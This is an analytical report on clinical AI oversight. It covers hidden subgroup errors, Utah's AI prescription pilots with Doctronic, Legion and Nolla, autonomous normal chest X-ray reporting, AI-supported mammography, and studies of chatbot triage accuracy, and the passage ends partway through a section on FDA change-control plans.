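The most direct method is a stratified audit, where reviewers draw a separate sample from each subgroup. In the worked example, a sample of 100 unusual claims would contain about 20 errors, too many to blame on chance. But the auditors must already suspect that the subgroup matters, and the files must record which cases belong to it. Even well-known groups often go unchecked. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 19% came with results by age group.

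Software can search for subgroups that nobody has named. Bissoto and colleagues did this for a model that detects enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They worked in three steps:

1. A separate, general-purpose image model turned each X-ray into a list of numbers that describe its appearance.
2. A clustering program combined these numbers with the heart model's own predictions and sorted the X-rays into 15 groups.
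3. The researchers measured the heart model's accuracy in each group, and checked which recorded facts, such as sex, weight or the angle of the X-ray, were unusually common there.

Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts about the patients, and from 61% to 92% across the method's 15 groups. In one of the 15, which included many heavy men, the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Part of the spread arises because enlarged hearts were far more common in some groups than in others. The method also sorts X-rays partly by the model's predictions, so it was likely to produce a group like the least accurate one, where the model called almost every heart enlarged.

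The researchers could not always explain what the search found. For example, two groups with similar recorded facts differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the model caught. The researchers suggest that a hospital could still send such patients to a specialist while it investigates. Other methods may produce groups that make no sense to a person. *HiBug2* (2025) says many early clustering tools have this problem.

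Clustering can also miss a real subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version using the classifier's own internal features. It partly recovered the chest drain problem, with drains in only 17% of the collapsed lungs in its high-error cluster, compared with 84% in its low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, it barely separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a general reason for such failures. Training teaches a network to ignore details that seem irrelevant, such as small differences between scanners. If one of those details causes errors, clusters of the network's own features may not show it. The separate image model that Bissoto and colleagues used may help.

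People who appeal or complain know things about their cases that the agency doesn't. One complaint reveals little about the system, but a pattern can point to a subgroup it handles badly. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such patterns that an agency can run as reports arrive. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all the people the system deals with.

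For example, suppose people over 60 make 20% of the claims but file 35% of the appeals, which is 1.75 times their share. They might appeal more readily. If the agency can assume that they file at most 1.25 times as many appeals per wrong decision as the average claimant, then the system wrongly decides their claims at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 / 1.25). On real data about mortgages and vaccine side effects, the test identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data researchers had first used to find them.

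Many appeals from a group can reveal a problem, but a low number doesn't show that the group is safe, because its members may not know they can appeal or may not have the time. The agency also has to look at the appeals together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the company for a reply. The paper reports no known enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in that database.

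Experienced staff can also list the kinds of case that each category contains. This needs no data about errors, so an agency can do it before the system decides anything. It is also a good way to catch facts that no file records. A caseworker in Belfast could probably have told HMRC that people there often travel through Dublin, and HMRC now leaves claimants in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland out of its checks. But the list will omit anything its writers don't know about, and new treatments, laws or habits can make it out of date. Experts can also read through the system's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains, but they may still overlook a subgroup so rare that only one or two of its cases turn up.

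Features that nobody recorded are the hardest to deal with, because an auditor can't draw a sample by them and a clustering program can find them only if they leave a trace in the data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a way to check whether such features exist, a statistical test of whether experts use information that an algorithm doesn't have. If doctors' judgments help predict which patients will do badly among those with identical data, the doctors must be using something the algorithm doesn't receive, perhaps how a patient looks or talks. The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors and a standard risk score for stomach and bowel bleeding, and concluded there was a case for keeping experts involved even where an algorithm is more accurate overall.

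A positive result gives an institution reason to ask its staff what they are noticing, though the test doesn't identify the missing fact. The test requires human judgments on the same cases and a record of how those cases turned out, so an agency has to collect this evidence before it reduces the role of the people who decide them.

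## How did Utah go from AI refills to AI first prescriptions?

In October 2025 Utah signed a contract that allows a company's AI to renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor checking every renewal. A year later the state authorized another company's AI to diagnose acne and choose a patient's first treatment. The two pilots use different software and require different medical skills. The refill system had not qualified for a wider role in between. After seven months, doctors were still checking every renewal, and the system could renew fewer drugs than at the start.

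Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs both pilots. It can arrange for regulators to suspend a rule for one company while the state studies whether the rule should change. The agency in charge of the field must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A pilot lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it won't intervene. The state's contracts are therefore the main control on the pilots.

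### The contract with Doctronic

Doctronic, the refill company, offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. Its contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is still titled a draft, but all the parties signed it in October 2025. The contract lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to blood thinners, that the AI may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, and it may not change the treatment or renew controlled substances.

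A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If a newer prescription shows a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for and how well it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates it.

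The contract reduces human review in three phases:

- Phase One: for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase Two: for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterward.
- Phase Three: doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The drugs and the type of request stay the same throughout, and only the amount the AI does unchecked increases. Before each step, Doctronic must report a set of benchmarks, including the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. The contract sets no pass mark for any of them, so whether doctors agreed with the AI 99% or 70% of the time would not settle whether Phase Two could begin. The office can end the pilot at any time for any reason,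 so it could stop a bad system, but nobody outside the office could tell in advance what it would count as bad.

The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (January 2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the contract requires this review for 250 patients in total. Five of the contract's 192 drugs belong to the class that prevents blood clots, so if patients had been spread evenly across the list, six or seven of the 250 would have been taking one of them.

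The office later changed the rule to roughly what the law firm had described. Each medication group now moves to Phase Two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes on the contract's list, doctors will have to review 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list advances. This is an improvement, but 250 cases are still too few to rule out rare errors. The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle has said that many people come back for a second or third prescription, so the 250 may come from far fewer than 250 people.

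Grouping drugs can also obscure the ones that need the most care. The contract lists flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, in the same class as common blood pressure pills. A run of 250 good decisions about those pills would have released flecainide too.

### Evidence from a different kind of case

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits to support the refill pilot. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

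An urgent-care visit usually starts with a new complaint, such as a cough, and ends with a short treatment. A renewal depends instead on whether a drug that someone has taken for years still suits them, since their kidneys, blood pressure or other medicines may have changed. The study didn't test that. Its headline figure was also lenient, because it included visits where the AI and the clinician agreed on the plan but not on the diagnosis. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the visits, and the plans probably agreed more often because many minor illnesses get the same treatment.

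The pilot itself would therefore have to provide the evidence on renewals. It went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The state announced it a few weeks later.

### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the main figures. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

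A second doctor then reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second doctor must have agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. This procedure could only raise the score, because the second doctor didn't review the renewals the first had approved and might have objected to some of them.

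Neither outlet gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If there had been 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, the first doctor would have questioned about 16 of them, and about five would have satisfied neither doctor. If four more renewals had satisfied neither doctor, the 97% would have fallen to 95%.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, they might not have known the patient had it. The office has since started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, says clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors who read the same incomplete answers can make the same mistake.

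The severity of the disagreements is more reassuring. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page from about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its AI's disagreements with its doctors on a published risk scale, and none it reported ranked above "minor-to-moderate." An outside team that deliberately tried to mislead the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping anyone, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

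Doctors judged that roughly 9% of all requests had been sent to them unnecessarily (0.28 × 0.31). Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of these. That would be useful to patients, but about twice as many requests went to a doctor for good reason, and a less cautious system might approve some of those too. The results so far come from the cautious version. The office welcomed the overcaution in its data sheet and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

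### The medical board objects

The contract described refills as a chance for the state medical board to learn about AI, and Doctronic was to share its benchmark results with the board. The board heard about the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter dated April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

Refills are common, but the board disputed the idea that they are clerical work. A doctor who renews a prescription may adjust the dose, notice a side effect or a dangerous combination of drugs, or realize that the treatment no longer works. The board warned that patients who keep renewing without such a check may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

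The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role was advisory. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal in Phase One. Officials promised that the AI would have to show "consistent safety" before Phase Two, but they did not define the term. They invited the board to help examine the data and future proposals.

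The reply deals well with the immediate danger. Doctors were reviewing every renewal in April, so suspending the pilot then would not have spared anyone an unchecked one, and it would have stopped the state from learning how often doctors disagreed with the AI. But the pilot is designed to phase out full review, so full review can't resolve an objection to what comes afterward. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised this problem in May, warning of pilots in which human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

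The dispute led the state's AI office and the board to form a joint working group that discusses new proposals. The office also recruited a prominent critic, Stanford health policy and law professor Michelle Mello, to its advisory group. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she had acknowledged the pilot's safeguards but found the contract unclear about who would be responsible for injuries. She also warned that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after adoption without the scrutiny it first received.

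### How much does a refill decision need to know?

Critics also objected that Doctronic could renew a drug without seeing the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed. A full record can also show failing kidneys, low blood pressure, a new diagnosis, or a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. On May 6, 2026 the office responded with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which weighs three options:

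- Doctronic could renew a drug only if it obtained the record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
- Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and would write down the reason if the patient declined.
- Nothing would change.

The office chose the middle option, mainly because ordinary refills also rely on limited records. It argued that requiring full records from Doctronic would hold AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet. Emergency doctors often prescribe for people they have never met. In busy practices, a covering clinician may approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see. In Utah, a pharmacist may give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

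The memorandum includes the best objection to its own argument. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, but Doctronic's AI has only their typed answers. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. The office concluded that the comparison was "not a complete defense" of Doctronic but still relied on it when recommending the middle option.

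The comparison has other weaknesses. An emergency refill covers a gap until the patient can reach a prescriber, while Doctronic can renew the same drug several times before a visit is due. The office also conceded that national data on how closely doctors review refills are limited. Even if doctors do approve many refills with little review, that doesn't show the practice is safe, and the memorandum itself links these hurried approvals to medication errors.

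Its other main argument is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine lab monitoring. This claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of what a full record adds. Doctronic may renew both drugs. The document also proposes new lab requirements for several drugs that remain on the list.

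The office has a stronger case for people who have no doctor. It cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults lack a primary care provider. Some of them might run out of medicine if Doctronic turned them away, and going without a blood pressure drug can be more dangerous than renewing it on incomplete information. That argument doesn't apply to patients who have a doctor and use Doctronic because it is quicker. If patients give honest reasons for declining to share their records, the office should be able to count how many belong to each group.

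The memorandum also proposed changes for particular drugs, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about them in public:

- Flecainide comes off the list.
- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, the AI must ask about bleeding, signs of a brain hemorrhage, other new medicines and planned procedures. Any "yes" sends the request to a doctor. Patients also need current lab results on file, a doctor's visit at around day 90, and a review twice a year after that.
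- The AI may not renew short courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone must see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.

These rules treat some refills as harder than others, which the original 250-patient gate did not. They also show what the state missed by not consulting the board earlier. Outside clinicians had screened the list before launch and removed several risky drugs, but they left flecainide on it. The new list may have gaps too. It doesn't include ticagrelor, another clot-preventing drug that Doctronic may renew, or the diuretics furosemide and torsemide, which can also upset the body's salt balance.

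The office later also removed butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, which had been on a list meant for drugs with little potential for abuse.

### The program widens before the first system advances

By the time the medical board wrote its letter, Utah had opened another refill pilot. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported the agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that uses AI, on April 8. Legion's AI may renew non-controlled drugs, such as common treatments for anxiety and depression, for stable patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* lists suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania and pregnancy among the reasons to refer a patient straight to a clinician.

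Legion's review schedule uses Doctronic's numbers. A clinician reviews the first 250 requests before completion and the next 1,000 afterward, and then samples cases every month. Nobody knew whether those numbers worked, because Doctronic had not yet passed the first 250 requests. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the office said on its web page that it had received two monthly reports and wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

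The risk of starting a second pilot so soon was limited because Legion's software had to start from full review, regardless of Doctronic's results. Its drugs weren't new to the program either, since Doctronic's list already included sertraline, fluoxetine and other antidepressants. But the second pilot gave the office more systems to supervise, and more patients would depend on an untested gate if it opened too early.

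What Doctronic itself was allowed to do changed little, and only became narrower. It was still in Phase One when Legion joined the program in April, when the office wrote its memorandum in May, and when Fierce Healthcare interviewed the founders after seven months. The office's FAQ, which already covers the pilots announced in October, describes the new rule for leaving Phase One but doesn't report that any group of drugs has met it. According to the FAQ, Doctronic's term ends in October 2026 and would not be extended automatically.

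On its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, a page listing the 190 drugs left after the two removals, Doctronic advertises the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop," but the contract grants that authority only from Phase Two. The company also hopes to add drugs once it has shown that the system is safe, possibly including injections for diabetes. The system's record on pills would cover only part of what an injection requires.

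### First prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced more clinical pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three of the pilots: August AI will handle refills, Expect Fitness will produce care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will write first prescriptions for acne. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

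In April the state had reassured the medical board that the AI could not start new prescriptions. Doctronic's AI still can't, but the promise covered only that company's contract. Less than six months later, the state allowed another company's AI to start them.

For a refill, a clinician has already made the diagnosis, but Nolla's AI has to diagnose the acne, judge how severe it is and choose a treatment. Even if every Doctronic renewal was correct, those results can't show whether Nolla's software will mistake another skin condition for acne.

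Nolla's task is harder than the refills Utah allowed first, but its mistakes will usually do less damage. A wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill, whereas an unsuitable acne cream will typically irritate the skin. Nolla may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin (Accutane), and must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

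The state also wrote a stricter gate for this kind of pilot.

| | Doctronic's original contract | Acne pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Review at the start | One doctor, before the prescription goes out | Two independent doctors, before the prescription goes out |
| Required to move on | 250 patients, with no pass mark | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases |
| Next stage | Doctors review every renewal afterward | Doctors review prescriptions afterward, every week |
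| Long-term checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% each month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must prevent the AI from prescribing. After a critical failure or a severe injury, the company must alert the state within 24 hours and return to full human review. Doctronic's original contract had no such automatic return to full review.

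Other terms seem to draw on the trouble with Doctronic, whose terms of service had said it could not be liable for malpractice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires it to submit its terms for review before it starts. Nolla may share anonymized data with state-vetted auditors. According to the FAQ, independent technical firms and academic health organizations will examine such pilots' decision logs and test their safeguards, so the state won't have to rely on the company's own doctors, as it did for Doctronic's early results.

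A pass mark makes the gate clearer, but the result can depend on how the state counts. Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals, which would fail a 95% test. Including the second reviewers raised the figure to 97%, which would pass. Two doctors will review every Nolla prescription, so its result could depend on whether one approval is enough or both must agree. A record of no missed hard stops is also weak evidence if very few patients had a condition that should have stopped the AI.

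The state has more requests waiting, and its slides for the medical board mention about 40 proposals for new pilots. In March, Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that pink eye and urinary tract infections are examples of problems routine enough for AI to diagnose safely. Acne is a comparatively safe place to start because the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. A pilot for urinary tract infections would lose that protection, since they usually call for antibiotic pills. What looks like a simple urinary infection can also turn out to be a kidney infection.

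## When may AI read scans or sort patients without a clinician?

Utah had to write its own requirements for AI prescriptions, but medical imaging already has some. In Europe, certified software may report certain scans as normal without a clinician, and a radiologist reads every scan the software doesn't clear. The evidence for letting AI decide how urgently a patient needs care is much weaker. In the United States, a company generally needs new evidence and a new authorization to put its medical software to a new use.

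### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and many of them are normal. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. If software could report the normal ones, radiologists would have more time for the rest.

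The software gives each X-ray a score for how likely it is to show something abnormal. If the score is below a threshold, the software reports the X-ray as normal. To choose the threshold, developers run the software on old X-rays that specialists have labeled and measure its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software holds back for a radiologist, and specificity is the share of normal X-rays that it clears. With a lower threshold, the software mistakenly clears fewer abnormal X-rays, but it also clears fewer normal ones.

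Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, tested this on X-rays of 1,961 adults from four Danish hospitals. About 37% were unremarkable, meaning that they showed none of the findings on a list the researchers had drawn up. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports how a commercial AI tool did at three thresholds. Applied to the whole sample, its percentages give roughly these counts:

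| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared (of 730) | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake (of 1,231) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 25 |

Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one clears 165 more unremarkable X-rays and misses 11 more abnormal ones, which is 15 more cleared for each extra miss. Loosening the threshold again clears another 41 and misses another 13, or about three more cleared for each extra miss. A hospital that compared only the share of unremarkable X-rays cleared at each threshold would not notice that the second change adds far more misses for each X-ray cleared.

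If a hospital only requires an AI to match radiologists' overall sensitivity, the AI may still miss more critical findings than they do. The original reports from the four hospitals had caught 87.2% of the abnormal X-rays. When set to the same sensitivity, the AI missed critical findings in 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays (about 27 patients), compared with 1.1% (about 14 patients) for the radiologists. Plesner told HCPLive that radiologists probably make less severe mistakes because they take the patient's situation into account. According to Links Medicus, the AI needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to miss no more critical findings than the radiologists did.

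An earlier study by Plesner's group, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), shows that a more cautious AI clears fewer X-rays. It tested Oxipit's ChestLink on 1,529 patients. ChestLink held back 616 of the 617 X-rays with critical findings for a radiologist, while the radiologists' reports had caught 93.5% of them. But it cleared only 120 X-rays, 28% of the normal ones and 7.8% of the total.

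The time saved also depends on what counts as normal. The earlier study counted X-rays as normal only if they had no abnormal findings, not even chronic changes, and 28% met that definition. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 reports by clinicians, who had considered 45% of the X-rays normal. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to define "normal" before hospitals start using AI this way.

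A report that correctly calls an X-ray normal can still mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. A radiologist who reads these details in the request can recommend the scan, but software that scores only the image doesn't have that information.

### Hospitals that already use it

ChestLink has a European certificate for reporting normal chest X-rays on its own. Its maker, Oxipit, lists Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands as one of the hospitals that have adopted it. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year. If ChestLink cleared 7.8% of them, as it did in Denmark, it would report about 1,800 a year. The real number could be well above or below that, because Leiden's patients may differ from those in Denmark.

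British law still requires a person to sign every report, so hospitals there don't let AI report X-rays alone. Two English hospital trusts have used software since 2022 and 2023 that labels some X-rays requested by family doctors as "high confidence normal" and shows staff the label. Over six weeks, it gave the label to 20% of 4,654 X-rays. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of another product at five hospital sites, in which the software assessed new X-rays but nobody acted on its results. A silent trial reveals mistakes on a hospital's current patients before those mistakes can hurt anyone. Plesner's team had only old X-rays, and he told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that hospitals should test one of the thresholds on new patients before wide use.

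A hospital can check the AI against radiologists' reports while radiologists read every X-ray, but it loses that comparison once they stop reading the ones the AI clears. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists keep reading a random selection of the cleared X-rays, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices on their own initiative. This would also help radiologists stay familiar with normal X-rays.

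Patients may not welcome AI that reads scans without a clinician. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed AI that works alone. Radiology professionals seem wary too. In an informal RSNA poll, 68% of respondents agreed that current AI isn't good enough to read chest X-rays without a radiologist.

### Replacing one of two readers

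Breast screening allows a smaller step, because in many European programs two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need only one reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

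ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier results, radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers. But those results couldn't show how many cancers the new method had missed.

To find out, the researchers waited for interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. This is a stronger test than checking whether the AI agrees with a radiologist, because it can reveal cancers that both overlooked. The wait meant that the final results came out in January 2026, although the workload results came out in 2023.

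HealthDay (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women compared with 93 in a trial of this size. ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading, and the evidence for that is convincing.

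The other final results also favor AI. According to epocrates, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Double reading caught 73.8% of the cancers found by the end of follow-up. The 29% rise in detection implies a share of about 80% in the AI group.

However, finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. Based on the same figures, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help tell these two groups apart.

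In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports less human review but can't show what would happen with none. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screening exams without a radiologist. MASAI used another company's product. Some of the trial's success may also have come from the marks that helped radiologists spot cancers, and those marks can't help if nobody looks at the mammogram.

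### Sorting patients by symptoms

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people on how soon to see a clinician. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 short descriptions of patients. They varied each one in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's reassurance, and collected 960 answers. Half of the descriptions had a single correct level of urgency:

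| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | Too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | Not urgent enough |

The errors did cluster at both ends of the severity range, but for different reasons. When patients with minor problems described only their symptoms, ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice 95% of the time. When the description included test results or a doctor's findings, that fell to 34%. Somebody with a sore throat at home has no strep test to report, so some of this caution was reasonable. ChatGPT Health didn't send any of these patients to an emergency department.

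The errors on emergencies are more worrying, but there is less evidence for them. The 64 answers covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In one answer, ChatGPT Health identified an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other classic emergencies, it never advised waiting in 128 answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it has trouble when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. Such cases can go unnoticed in a category when the AI handles all the better-known ones correctly, as with the untreated collapsed lungs among the X-rays.

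Reassurance from friends or family, together with a few false alarms, raised the rate of changed advice in borderline cases from 3% to 13%, though nearly all of the changed advice was still acceptable. A more serious problem was that a crisis-line banner appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, and less reliably for some of the more serious ones.

A follow-up study casts doubt on the 52% error rate for emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original instructions, which demanded one of four letters, the models underestimated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words, the models underestimated 50% when answering freely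 and 21% when asked for a letter.

The free-form answers were often better than their scores. A typical one told the diabetic patient to check their blood sugar, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. The scoring had no category for conditional advice, so it usually counted this as "within 24–48 hours." Conditional advice would be a mistake in a multiple-choice exam but could be a sensible way to start a conversation. Neither study let the patient reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend that future tests script the patient's answers so that a model can ask questions before it decides.

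The two studies also differ on the right answer for the asthma patient. Three doctors on the Mount Sinai team classed the case as an emergency, while the doctor who checked the second study did not. If that doctor is right, most of ChatGPT Health's emergency errors were not errors. If the Mount Sinai doctors are right, the problem extends to the other models, which also tended to underestimate the case when they had only the symptoms.

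Newer models still underestimate urgency, and they do so more often in high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of high-risk cases and 3% of the others, compared with 16% and 6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% and 9% for Grok 4.1. Part of the gap between high-risk and other cases is unavoidable, because the urgency of a case at the lowest level can't be underestimated.

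A chatbot's own confidence may not help catch these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the models underestimated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time, so a clinic that asked staff to check only uncertain answers would have caught none of them. The models reported high confidence in 96% of all their rated answers.

People also make mistakes in triage. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* covered about 1,500 children. Nurses chose the same urgency level as physicians 53% of the time, compared with 76% for ChatGPT 4o, an old model, and 47% for Grok 3. A physician's rating isn't always correct, and a nurse can examine a child again if something changes. Still, a fair test of whether AI may triage without a clinician should compare it with the care patients would otherwise get. It should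 also count missed emergencies separately, since an average can hide them.

### What US law requires before a new use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device for a stated purpose, called its intended use. If the maker changes that purpose, or changes anything else that could significantly affect safety, it must generally send the FDA new evidence and wait for a decision. This is a problem for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it several times a year.

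Since December 2022, the law has allowed a partial exception called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA approves the plan, it can make those changes later without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

1. A list of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
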